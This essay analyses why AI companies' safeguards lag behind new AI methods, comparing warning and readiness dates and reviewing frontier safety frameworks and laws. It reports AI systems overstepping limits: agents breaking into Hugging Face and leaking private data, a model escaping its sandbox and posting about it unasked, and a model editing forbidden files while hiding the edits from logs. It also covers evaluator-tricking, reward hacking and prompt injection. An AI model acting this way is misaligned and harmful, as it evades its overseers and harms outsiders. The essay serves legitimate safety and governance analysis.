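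People who expect gradual progress can cite every success so far. GPT-2 could translate, though terribly, before GPT-3 existed, and WebGPT could browse the web more than a year before ChatGPT had plugins. But these systems all learned by imitating text, so they don't show whether progress would also be gradual without imitation. AlphaGo Zero learned without imitation and went from random play to far above human level in three days. Even so, the field already expected strong Go programs, because there had been decades of weaker ones and AlphaGo Zero's makers had already built one that beat a champion.

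Language models may also become good enough at research to find the new method themselves. The method would then probably appear first inside a large company that already monitors its models. That monitoring would help only if the company extended it to the new system. OpenAI, for example, failed to extend its monitoring to its hacking tests in July 2026.

Not all present safeguards would carry over poorly. Reading a chain of thought would be useless on a system that does not reason in words, and training on human feedback might be too. But isolating a test machine from the internet, recording every action, protecting the weights from theft and giving someone the authority to stop a run depend much less on how the system works. Byrnes himself wants procedures for testing in isolation to be ready before the new method looks relevant at all. Companies can practise these measures on the models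 they have, and the Hugging Face break-in shows how much practice they still need.

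## Why early warnings did not become tests

The table compares bets that have already succeeded, because nobody can yet judge how well companies have prepared for bets that are still open. It lists one or two well-documented risks from each bet. In the last row, the model did its damage during a test, so the table gives the date of the Hugging Face break-in instead of the date of first use.

| Bet and risk | First success | Warning date | First use | Readiness date | Lead time | Readiness gap |
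|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling up (GPT-3): misleading news articles | February 2019 at the latest | February 2019 | June 2020 | June to September 2020 | 16 months | 0 to 3 months |
| Human feedback: agents that trick evaluators | About late 2020 | June 2017 | November 2022 | May 2025 at the earliest | 65 months | At least 29 months |
| Reasoning models: written reasoning omits the real cause of an answer | Mid-2023 | May 2023 | September 2024 | December 2025 at the earliest | 16 months | At least 15 months |
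| Reasoning models: one round of tests understates ability | Mid-2023 | April 2025 at the latest | September 2024 | None by September 2026 | −7 months at worst | At least 23 months |
| Agents: text on a page overrides instructions | December 2021 at the latest | February 2023 | March 2023 | None by February 2026 | 1 month | At least 35 months |
| Agents: misuse of web forms with no attacker | December 2021 at the latest | December 2021 | October 2024 | None confirmed by October 2026 | 34 months | At least 24 months |
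| Long-running models: agents exploit a faulty test system | 20 May 2026 at the latest | September 2024 | 11 July 2026 (break-in) | 18 August 2026, if the monitoring works | 22 months | At most 38 days |

In six of the seven rows, somebody had stated the risk in time, but more warning time did not lead to shorter delays. OpenAI had 65 months of warning about evaluators being tricked and was still at least 29 months late, while 16 months of warning about fake news led to a safeguard within three months of GPT-3's launch. Seven hand-picked rows can't support a statistical claim, but they are evidence against the idea that companies were late because nobody had warned them.

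In most cases the companies also had something to test. At least ten months passed between first success and first use for every bet except the long-running models, for which OpenAI had as little as 52 days.

Some safeguards came quickly once a company wanted them. OpenAI, for example, added new monitoring after the break-in and sycophancy tests after the GPT-4o update. So in both cases, the work was possible during much of the delay, but nobody was doing it.

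### Four explanations

Everyone in a company can know about a risk without anyone being responsible for it. Sycophancy in GPT-4o is the clearest example. OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy, and its researchers were working on related problems, such as models that mirror their users, but the company admits that this research had not "become part of the deployment process".

The reasoning models are evidence against this explanation. Pachocki writes that OpenAI saw the potential of monitoring the chain of thought while developing the method. He says it hid o1-preview's reasoning from users mainly to avoid later pressure to train that reasoning to look good, and secondarily to stop competitors from copying the model. He wrote this two years after the release, but if he is right, senior people owned the problem from the start. Yet OpenAI did not publish its monitorability tests until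 15 months after the release. Reward hacking also had owners. OpenAI says it has invested significantly in finding and patching such tricks, which it illustrates with a decade-old boat-racing game where an agent kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race.

Another explanation is that the tests suited the previous kind of system. This fits the long-running model that OpenAI's staff used in 2026. OpenAI had designed its tests for shorter tasks, so they missed what a more persistent model would do. It also fits the token budgets that were too small for reasoning models. It does not fit the GPT-4o update, which was the same kind of system as the version it replaced, and Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests had already been public for 18 months.

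Sometimes a warning sign does not reach anyone who can stop the work. An agent left its first note for other agents on 12 May 2026, 60 days before the Hugging Face break-in, and the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about the notes. OpenAI's technical report says only that some early signals "could" have led to a faster response, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI wrote "should" in an article published the same day, which comes closer to admitting fault. The company has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

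But people can also receive a warning and not be persuaded by it. OpenAI heard from testers who thought the GPT-4o update felt slightly off, and launched it anyway. Even in the Hugging Face case, the 27 June alert reached on-call staff, who decided the test could continue.

The last explanation is that research settings lack the safeguards of products. The Hugging Face break-in strongly supports this, as does the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police during an internal exercise. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems in pre-release tests. The EU's AI Act also treats research and products differently. It requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents only once a model is on the market, and the main model in the break-in never was, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier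 signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, was already a product, so the exemption may not cover the whole incident.

This explanation does not cover most of the cases in the table. ChatGPT, o1-preview and the ChatGPT plugins were all products or public trials, and each has a readiness gap of at least 15 months.

Prompt injection fits none of the four well. OpenAI and Anthropic had people working on it, tests for it and safeguards in the product, but no solution. They released the agents anyway and warned customers about prompt injection at launch.

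Across the cases, developers had not decided what result would stop their work. Several warnings did become tests, but without that decision the tests could not stop anything. OpenAI tested Operator for prompt injection, and o1-preview and GPT-4o for deception, but did not publish a score that would have cancelled a release.

### The dispute over learning from use

OpenAI drew a different lesson from its long-running model, that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior." A company should therefore test what it can, give a few people access, watch closely, and keep the ability to pause or roll back. OpenAI reports that when it improved the model on tests built from its real failures, the model also behaved more safely in later use. It gives no figures, but the finding matters because the model might have learned only to pass the new tests.

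OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* sets out the theory behind this approach. The company once expected human-level AI to arrive in a single jump. Developers could then only practise for the jump by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need, which OpenAI says it did with GPT-2. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. People can learn from each one how to make the next one safe, so on this view "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

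Miles Brundage, the former head of policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that the post tips OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. A company lacks that kind of evidence when a new method has just started to work.

MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, which gives one staff member's opinion, disputes the theory itself. In forecasting, continuous progress means progress that follows the existing trend, which can be predictable and still very fast. OpenAI expects AI to change the world more than the last five centuries did, starting within a few years, and the response argues that knowing this in advance does not make it manageable. It also argues that evidence can come from existing systems, since scientists can test a theory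 against what they have already observed. If a theory predicts that an experiment could kill everyone, it says, nobody is obliged to run the experiment, and a company that wants to should have to show that it is safe.

Much of this argument holds even for people who don't expect extinction, because internal use can also cause ordinary harms that are irreversible. During the July break-ins, OpenAI's agents also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and got into a user's account at another service. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI can ask for the dataset to be taken down, but anyone who has already copied it will still have the data. None of these outsiders had agreed to take part in the experiment.

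OpenAI could answer that this was not the limited, monitored use it recommends, because the monitors were not running. That is a fair defence of the principle, but an awkward one for OpenAI, which had published the principle more than a year earlier. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2026) that the pauses after the incident were a good first step but that serious preventive controls "still seem to be missing". A test machine with no internet access is an example of a preventive control, because it makes some mistakes impossible, whereas a monitor that alerts an engineer limits the damage after a mistake.

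The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. OpenAI accepts that the risks of some future model may outweigh its benefits. In that case, it might test the model only in secure settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release the tools and technologies the AI develops without releasing the AI itself. OpenAI said in an earlier post on planning for human-level AI that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted.

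Learning from use is a good policy only if the first serious failure of a new system will be small and reversible. The sycophantic GPT-4o was that kind of failure, because OpenAI could restore the old version. Publishing a model's weights, however, can't be undone. A company therefore has to know beforehand whether its mistake will be small and reversible, and with an unfamiliar method it often won't.

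### Does early safety work go to waste?

Some people doubt that much safety work can be done before a system exists. Pachocki observes that concrete progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been intertwined with progress in AI. His examples are training on human feedback and reading a model's chain of thought, which was hardly possible until models could reason in words.

Dario Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* argues that people who do not build AI systems underestimate how easily neat arguments about those systems turn out to be wrong. Theorists had long assumed that a powerful AI would pursue one narrow goal with complete consistency. Anthropic's researchers instead found that models are far more complicated psychologically, with a range of humanlike personas that they pick up from human writing. Safety work based on the old assumption would have prepared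 for a different kind of system.

Some effort in the earlier cases was wasted in this way. OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's output to hinder propagandists, and Christiano planned to use methods such as debate, which needed much larger language models than he expected.

Other early work remained useful. Training on human feedback began with Atari games and simulated robots, and was later used to train ChatGPT. Turpin and colleagues' finding about written reasoning also held for reasoning models, and Nakano and colleagues' warning about web forms proved justified.

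Most of the safety research that lasted studied a failure in whatever model was available, while the research that was wasted depended on a guess about who would misuse a model or how large a model would have to be. A handful of examples can't establish a rule, particularly since people remember the predictions that came true. But these examples suggest that the age of safety research is a poor guide to whether it will be wasted.

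### Smooth progress and sudden risks

If AI progress is smooth, there may be no real surprises to prepare for. The best-known version of the claim that it is smooth appears in an essay by Amodei, which Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei writes that every few months the public decides either that AI has stalled or that some breakthrough has changed everything, while he sees "a smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities". He bases this on the scaling laws that he and his co-founders helped document, and on about a decade in which the trend has held.

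*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic paper that Amodei co-wrote, explains why predictable scaling is limited comfort. It found that a model's average performance improves predictably with scale, but particular abilities can appear abruptly. The paper compares this to the weather, where a season's average is much easier to predict than a single day.

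Their clearest example is three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters were correct less than 1 per cent of the time, while the 13-billion version was correct 8 per cent of the time and the 175-billion version 80 per cent. On a broad test of knowledge where guessing scores 25 per cent, DeepMind's Gopher scored below 30 per cent at every size under 6 billion parameters, but 60 per cent at 280 billion.

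Simple arithmetic shows how a jump can come out of a smooth trend. Suppose a task has ten steps and fails if any one of them fails. The chance of completing it is p^10, where p is the chance of getting each step right:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 0.6 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 11 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 60 per cent |

An ability that seems to appear suddenly when testers record only completed tasks can be seen coming if they score each step. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) similarly notes that a different measure may make some abilities predictable further ahead, but leaves open how far. AISI's simulated network attack is scored by the number of steps completed out of 32. Scoring steps works only if somebody has already thought of the task. Ganguli and colleagues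 add that people can type anything into a language model, so whole areas of ability may stay unknown until someone happens to ask. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, found that they could get it to discuss any subject.

The kind of risk can also change when a model's ability hardly changes. A hostile web page could not attack ChatGPT's users through the chatbot until OpenAI connected ChatGPT to the web in March 2023. The new danger came from the connection, which a company can switch on in a day. Publishing a model's weights also changes the risk with little change in ability, as did the message board that OpenAI's agents built out of a tool for installing software. A chart of average ability would show none of these events. OpenAI calls chain-of-thought models a "new paradigm" in its account of continuous progress. The two claims are consistent if the curve measures ability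 and the paradigm determines which safeguards work.

Amodei's claim is therefore compatible with the worry about sudden risks. He seems to agree, since he warns that dangerous behaviour could arise in training without showing up in tests or small-scale use. His record comes from one family of methods, so it can't settle Byrnes's argument about a different one. Ganguli and colleagues even suggest that smooth progress makes the problem worse, because investors can be fairly sure that a bigger model will be better overall, so companies build it quickly without knowing which particular abilities it will have.

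### When changes arrive faster than responses

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give a simple condition for trouble:

τ_capability < τ_response

Here τ_capability is the typical time between important changes to the systems in use, and τ_response is the time people need to assess a change and put an adequate safeguard in place. If τ_capability is shorter than τ_response, a new change can arrive before people have dealt with the last one.

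The comparison table allows a rough check. Five new kinds of system appeared in the 73 months from GPT-3's private beta in June 2020 to the break-in of July 2026, or one about every 18 months. At least four of the seven readiness gaps are longer than that, so the condition seems to hold. But a readiness gap is how long companies took, while τ_response is how long they needed, which for sycophancy may have been weeks.

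Even where the condition holds, safety may not be falling further behind. Suppose that a new kind of system arrives every 18 months and each safeguard takes 24 months to build. If a separate team starts work as each system arrives, the backlog will stay at one or two systems. If a single team handles the systems one after another, it will finish five safeguards in ten years while six or seven systems arrive, and the backlog will keep growing. The delays are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on how many teams work on safeguards at once.

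Sienicki and Sienicki give further reasons for caution. An existing restriction may already cover the new system, or a company may hold a release back until the safeguard is ready, as OpenAI said it would with Astra. The size of each change matters as well as its timing. They write the gap between ability and control as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

where C_AI is what AI systems can do that matters and C_control is people's capacity to assess, restrict and interrupt them. G grows only if the first term rises faster than the second, and nobody has a common unit for measuring both. A growing gap might still leave enough protection for a while, and a constant one might already be unsafe.

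Several people expect response times to be the harder of the two to change. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, note that institutions already take years to understand a new technology and may not speed up when AI starts doing the research. Safety research may also gain less from automation than other AI research, because its results are harder to measure, especially if a model hides its misbehaviour.

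Automation could also shorten response times, because AI agents leave detailed logs and a company can watch them continuously in a way that human employees would not accept. Chan and colleagues want companies to measure which effect is larger. Their proposals include counting how often AI systems subvert oversight, checking past work for errors that reviewers missed, and recording whether AI speeds up safety teams as much as it speeds up everyone else.

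## What company safety rules ask of a research project

A company can decide in advance which result will stop its work and publish that decision in a safety framework. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve that have published theirs.

If researchers at one of these companies get an unlikely method to work and their colleagues want to try the model the next morning, whether anyone has to examine it first depends on what triggers the company's rules. The trigger could be a dangerous level of ability, a training run, use inside the company or a public release.

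### OpenAI: deployments that might cross a threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical work, hacking, and speeding up AI research. It sets two thresholds for each. A model at the "High" level makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at the "Critical" level opens a new route to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards while developing it. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

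A review normally starts with a planned deployment. OpenAI applies the framework to any deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" that its existing safeguards don't address. That includes every leading model it plans to release. The framework also covers "significant agents deployed only internally" if they substantially advance what AI can do, and this provision matters most for a research project. OpenAI may select a model for review earlier in development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk.

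The three researchers' model would therefore get a review before their colleagues used it only if somebody already thought it was significant and possibly near a threshold. The long-running model that disproved Erdős's conjecture would probably qualify, but an early reasoning model like the one OpenAI had in 2023 probably would not, because it answered questions and was not an agent.

Even a reviewed model may face few requirements. At the High level, OpenAI requires safeguards against a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) only for hacking ability, and only for "large-scale internal deployment". For a model that speeds up AI research, the High level requires only security controls, such as protection against theft, even though such a model would do most of its work inside the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early critique, welcomed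 the attention to misalignment during internal use but concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI does not state how sure it must be that a safeguard works.

OpenAI tracks an ability only if it meets five conditions, one of which is that testers can measure it. When a method has just started to work, there may be no test for its particular dangers. OpenAI puts some less understood abilities on a second list, including acting for a long time without direction and undermining safeguards. It had listed both 15 months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. But listing an ability there leads mainly to more research, unless the model has also crossed one of the main thresholds.

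OpenAI published the framework nine days before it began rolling out the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The framework was little help with that update, because sycophancy is not one of its tracked capabilities and the update was not a leap in capability.

OpenAI had also not finished its rules for the Critical level. Its framework required it to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In mid-August 2026, when it already thought Astra might be Critical for hacking, OpenAI was still promising the update. By then it had written new security requirements and let some of Astra's training continue under them, while much of the other work stayed paused. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first Critical model. OpenAI can reasonably argue that the new requirements were the missing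 safeguards, but it wrote them only when it had a model that might cross the threshold, which it had foreseen for at least 16 months.

OpenAI may be moving safety review to an earlier stage. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce safety documents "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally these would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation. This requirement would catch a danger before anyone planned a product, but it would probably not apply to the three researchers, whose experiment would be too small to count as a frontier run. OpenAI was still working on the framework that would turn these practices into rules.

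### Anthropic: an analysis within 30 days

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it will do itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. It says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations alone, because if a careful company pauses while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace.

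The July 2026 version has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems trusted with enough access to commit serious sabotage, and one for the automation of research. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its public models. The report also covers internal models that Anthropic judges to pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones. At a minimum, these include any model it uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research".

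If such an internal model appears between reports, Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within "30 days of determining" that the risk is significantly greater. The deadline depends on when Anthropic reaches that judgement, not on when people start using the model, so no deadline applies if nobody makes the judgement. Suppose the three researchers' colleagues start using their model on 3 March and Anthropic decides on 20 March that it is significantly riskier than earlier ones. The analysis is then due by 19 April, 47 days after first use.

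The policy gives the Responsible Scaling Officer the duty to approve "relevant" decisions about development and deployment. These could include decisions about a surprising research model, but only if someone considers them relevant. Anthropic must also explain in its next Risk Report how it decided to start using such a model internally, and whether that decision still looks reasonable. This is a useful check on judgement, but it comes after the decision has been made.

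Anthropic's "eyes on everything" plan would suit unexpected successes better. Anthropic wants to keep records of all critical AI development in one place and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour, so nobody would need to recognise a project as important before the search began. However, the plan is tied to the threshold for automated research, and Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public targets rather than hard commitments.

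Anthropic's strongest promise in the policy applies if it has pulled ahead of its competitors, which a successful long shot could cause. If Anthropic has or is about to have a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Clear evidence about competitors is hard to get. OpenAI had a working reasoning model for more than ten months before its rivals saw one, so a company can easily be wrong about whether it is ahead.

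### Google DeepMind: large internal rollouts

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) is based on levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. The company promises to check whether models have reached these levels "throughout the model lifecycle", which could include a research project. This is a weaker duty than holding a model back until someone has reviewed it.

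Google DeepMind added a review of internal use in version 3.0 of its safety rules. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company would require a safety case before public release, and for "large-scale internal rollouts" once a model had reached certain thresholds. Under that rule, a few colleagues could try out a new model without a safety case, because that would not be a large-scale rollout. The rule is better suited to a tool that thousands of the company's engineers are about to adopt.

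An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new version an improvement, mainly because it adds capability levels and stricter security. But it calls the new governance section thin and says the company still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

All three companies consider internal use, but none clearly requires a review before a few colleagues first try a small project's model. This is partly sensible, because researchers try out new models constantly, and a full review of each would use up the safety staff's time on models that can do nothing dangerous. The weakness is that the companies decide which models to review by how capable or widely used they are. When a new method starts to work, nobody has measured the model's capabilities and hardly anyone is using it.

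### How assessors score the frameworks on unknown risks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company on each criterion, the paper gives a score, a quotation that supports it and a suggested improvement.

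Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8 per cent. The table also includes a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
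| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Most of the companies scored near zero on promises to look for previously unknown risks. Stelling and colleagues wanted open-ended red teaming, in which testers search a model for dangers that no one has listed. The companies mostly described tests for dangers they had already named, such as biological weapons and hacking. A company could therefore follow its framework perfectly and still miss a new kind of danger. OpenAI missed some with GPT-2, when it listed four misuses and later found many others.

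All twelve companies also scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. Without such a definition, a worrying result on a new model leads to an argument about what "severe" or "acceptable" means, while researchers are excited and competitors may be close.

The scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than that. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that scoring involves judgement and that they checked whether a commitment exists more than whether it is good. A standard from nuclear power, which has had decades to develop, is also hard for a young industry to meet. The peer ceiling addresses that objection well because it uses only promises that AI companies have already made.

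Anthropic and Google DeepMind have revised their frameworks since the assessment. Anthropic's Risk Reports must now explain how the company chose which catastrophic risks to assess. The explanation gives readers grounds to ask why a risk is missing, though writing it would not uncover unknown risks.

### What the law requires for internal models

California's law SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a framework describing how they manage risk, including the risk from models they use only internally. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to write vaguely. Most of the frameworks already use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, which makes those commitments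 hard to violate.

Developers can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The law is weaker on models that a company never releases, so the duty to report serious incidents did not cover the main model in the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how one company interprets these duties. OpenAI wrote it separately from the Preparedness Framework to satisfy both California and the EU. It applies to released models and "in some cases" to models used internally, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight. That concern fits what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. But the framework defines the risks it covers by harms such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and no reported losses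 from the break-in come near that.

Whether the law requires the document also depends on how much compute was used to train the model. The three researchers' model could fall below the legal thresholds even if it were very capable, as DeepSeek's R1 fell below the EU's. Legal duties on internal use are therefore more likely to apply to a large model that a company already knows is important than to an experiment that uses little compute.

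### Safeguards that stay switched off

Rules on internal use achieve little if companies have not put the safeguards in place. Alan Chan, a research fellow at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in Washington on 29 September 2026 that models inside AI companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that Chan called this "potentially a factor" in recent incidents, without naming one. Chan also doubted that the tests companies publish before releasing a model represent how they have used it.

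The day before the briefing, Chan published a paper on automated AI research with co-authors who included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Both companies had already admitted much of what he described. OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic said in July that Claude models had hacked three companies during tests that lacked the monitoring and classifiers it uses on public versions.

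These admissions concern tests of hacking, so they don't show that ordinary research is equally unprotected. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, though it admitted in August that it had not monitored every run in which models used tools. In late September it disclosed another escape from a test environment and paused training for the second time in three months, according to Gioino.

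OpenAI's newer monitoring rule, which covers models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, is a large improvement for successors to known models. The rule is circular for models built with an unfamiliar method, because someone has to test such a model to learn whether it is that capable, and the test may itself need monitoring. The company could avoid this problem by monitoring every new kind of model until it knows more about it.

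OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, assigns different safeguards to different stages. Researchers are to contain models in isolated test environments. When staff use a model, the company tests its alignment and watches its behaviour closely. At public release, the company adds protection against misuse by large numbers of people. Containment during research would help most with a surprising success, because it does not require anyone to have predicted what the model can do.

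### Claude Mythos Preview: a restriction without a threshold

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public. The company said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than most human experts, including zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and browsers. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reports that the model produced 181 successful exploits in a test on part of the Firefox browser, compared with two for a model from the previous generation. The process of finding and exploiting a flaw was largely automatic and took hours.

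The increase is about ninetyfold in one generation. It would have been very hard to forecast from the older model's two successes, even though Anthropic was building a larger successor in the usual way rather than betting on an unconventional method.

The model had also behaved recklessly. Anthropic put an earlier version in a closed test environment and told it to try to escape. It escaped, reached the internet and emailed the researcher in charge. Then, without being asked, it described its escape on several obscure public websites. In another case, the model used a flaw in file permissions to edit files it was not allowed to change, and kept the edits out of the system's logs.

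According to Tech Newsday, Anthropic gave access only to a limited group of technology partners because of both the model's hacking ability and its recklessness. The article does not say when Anthropic discovered the ability or when the restriction ended, so it is unclear how long Anthropic had to prepare or how long the public waited. But an earlier version had already broken out of its test environment, so Anthropic knew about some of the danger before the final version existed.

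The restriction seems to have come from a judgement made at the time rather than a written threshold. Anthropic's July 2026 policy has no threshold for hacking, and the company's notes on the two revisions it made after the restriction, in April and May, do not mention removing one. The sabotage threshold might apply to the recklessness, but for that threshold Anthropic plans to describe the risk and its monitoring in its reports, not to withhold a model from customers. On 2 April, eight days before Tech Newsday's article, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could pause development or take similar measures "in any circumstances in which we deem them appropriate", even if the policy did not require them.

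OpenAI's written rules would have covered Mythos Preview. A model that can automate the discovery and exploitation of important flaws reaches the High level, which requires safeguards before release, and Mythos Preview may have been close to Critical. When OpenAI slowed down Astra four months later, it could cite a threshold it had published in 2025, and outsiders could check its conduct against the text. Nobody can check Anthropic's decision that way, and another chief executive under more commercial pressure could have decided differently without breaking any rule.

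A company can also use judgement on a danger that nobody thought to list. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview is an encouraging example, but it provides little evidence about obscure projects, because Mythos Preview was a major model that Anthropic had tested at length and its abilities were impossible to overlook. Withholding it from the public also did not protect outsiders from Anthropic's own tests, and the three companies that Claude models hacked were not customers of an unreleased model.

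## Practices that would prepare for unlikely bets

A company working on an obscure project, unlike Claude Mythos Preview, has to decide how much to spend on safety preparation before the project has produced any results. Most of that money will go to projects that fail.

### When early work pays

For illustration, suppose a company runs ten independent projects, each with a 10 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 per cent, and the chance that two or more succeed is 26 per cent. An unlikely success is therefore normal for the company as a whole.

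For a single project, let

- p be its chance of success
- S be the number of months of readiness gap that early work would remove
- D be the expected harm for each month in which people use the system without the safeguard
- C be the cost of the early work.

Early work pays when C < p × S × D.

Suppose a test costs $300,000 to build and the project has a 10 per cent chance of success. If the project succeeds, having started early makes the test available six months sooner, and each month without the test causes $1 million of harm on average. The expected benefit of starting early is then 0.1 × 6 × $1 million = $600,000, twice the cost of the test.

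Real projects are seldom independent. Suppose that all ten projects depend on one idea, which has an even chance of being right. If it is right, each project has a 20 per cent chance of success, and if it is wrong, they all fail. Each project still has a 10 per cent chance overall, so the calculation for a single project does not change. But the chance of at least one success falls to 45 per cent, and when any projects succeed, an average of 2.2 do, instead of 1.5. A small safety team would have longer quiet periods and then several new systems at once.

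A safeguard that works for any of the ten projects is worth far more than one built for a single project. Even if it prevented harm from only one success, it would be worth $3.9 million (0.65 × 6 × $1 million) with independent projects and $2.7 million with the correlated ones.

D is the least reliable number because nobody has seen the system in use. Suppose D is probably $100,000 a month but has a 10 per cent chance of being $10 million. The average is then $1.09 million a month, and early work is worth about $650,000. If that chance is only 3 per cent, early work is worth about $240,000, which is less than it costs. Nobody can tell 3 per cent from 10 per cent for a system that does not exist. A company can instead work out the break-even value of D, C/(p × S), which is $500,000 a month here, and ask whether harm on that scale is plausible.

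The answer also depends on whose harm counts. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between AI companies. With three companies, each takes into account only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. A company that counted only a third of the harm in the first example would value early work at $200,000 and decide not to do it, although the work is worth $600,000 to everyone together.

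### Preparing before the first success

The practice that requires the least work is writing a one-page statement when a company funds a project. The project's leader and a safety researcher spend a day listing the safety assumptions that would fail if the project succeeded. Most current safeguards assume that a model's weights stay fixed after release, that it reasons in words, that customers give it no more computing time than testers did, that it works alone, and that it stops when something blocks it. Each of these assumptions has already failed or would fail if one of the open bets succeeded.

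The statement has to cover the method as well as the goal. For OpenAI's reasoning models, a statement that covered only the goal of saving training data would have alarmed nobody. There is some evidence that people can write useful statements. Nakano and colleagues foresaw the misuse of web forms while their own web agent was still very limited. But no release test followed for years, so the statement should also name a test and the person who will build it if the project starts to work.

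A register of bets collects these pages in one place. Each quarter, a member of the safety team asks every project's leader and one sceptical colleague to estimate the project's chance of success within a year. This takes perhaps an hour per project. The forecasts show where to spend money. If the chance in the first example rose from 10 to 40 per cent after some good results, early work would be worth $2.4 million instead of $600,000.

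The evidence for such forecasts is weak. OpenAI's researchers disagreed about their reasoning model even after they had seen it work, and its employees badly underestimated ChatGPT's audience. A register would at least expose consistent mistakes. If ten independent projects each had a 10 per cent chance of success, three or more would succeed only 7 per cent of the time, so a company that saw three succeed in a year should suspect that its forecasts were too low.

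A safety researcher who works inside the team sees results the day they arrive and can start testing at once. This costs a salary, or part of one if the researcher covers several small projects. Pachocki's account of the reasoning models gives some support for this arrangement, because people close to that work saw early that they could monitor the chain of thought. But a researcher who works this closely with the team may come to share its enthusiasm, so they should report to someone outside the project.

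An outsider is less likely to have that problem. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, like that of bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The evaluators would examine the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. A few evaluators cannot follow every experiment in a large company, so they would need something like the register to know where to look.

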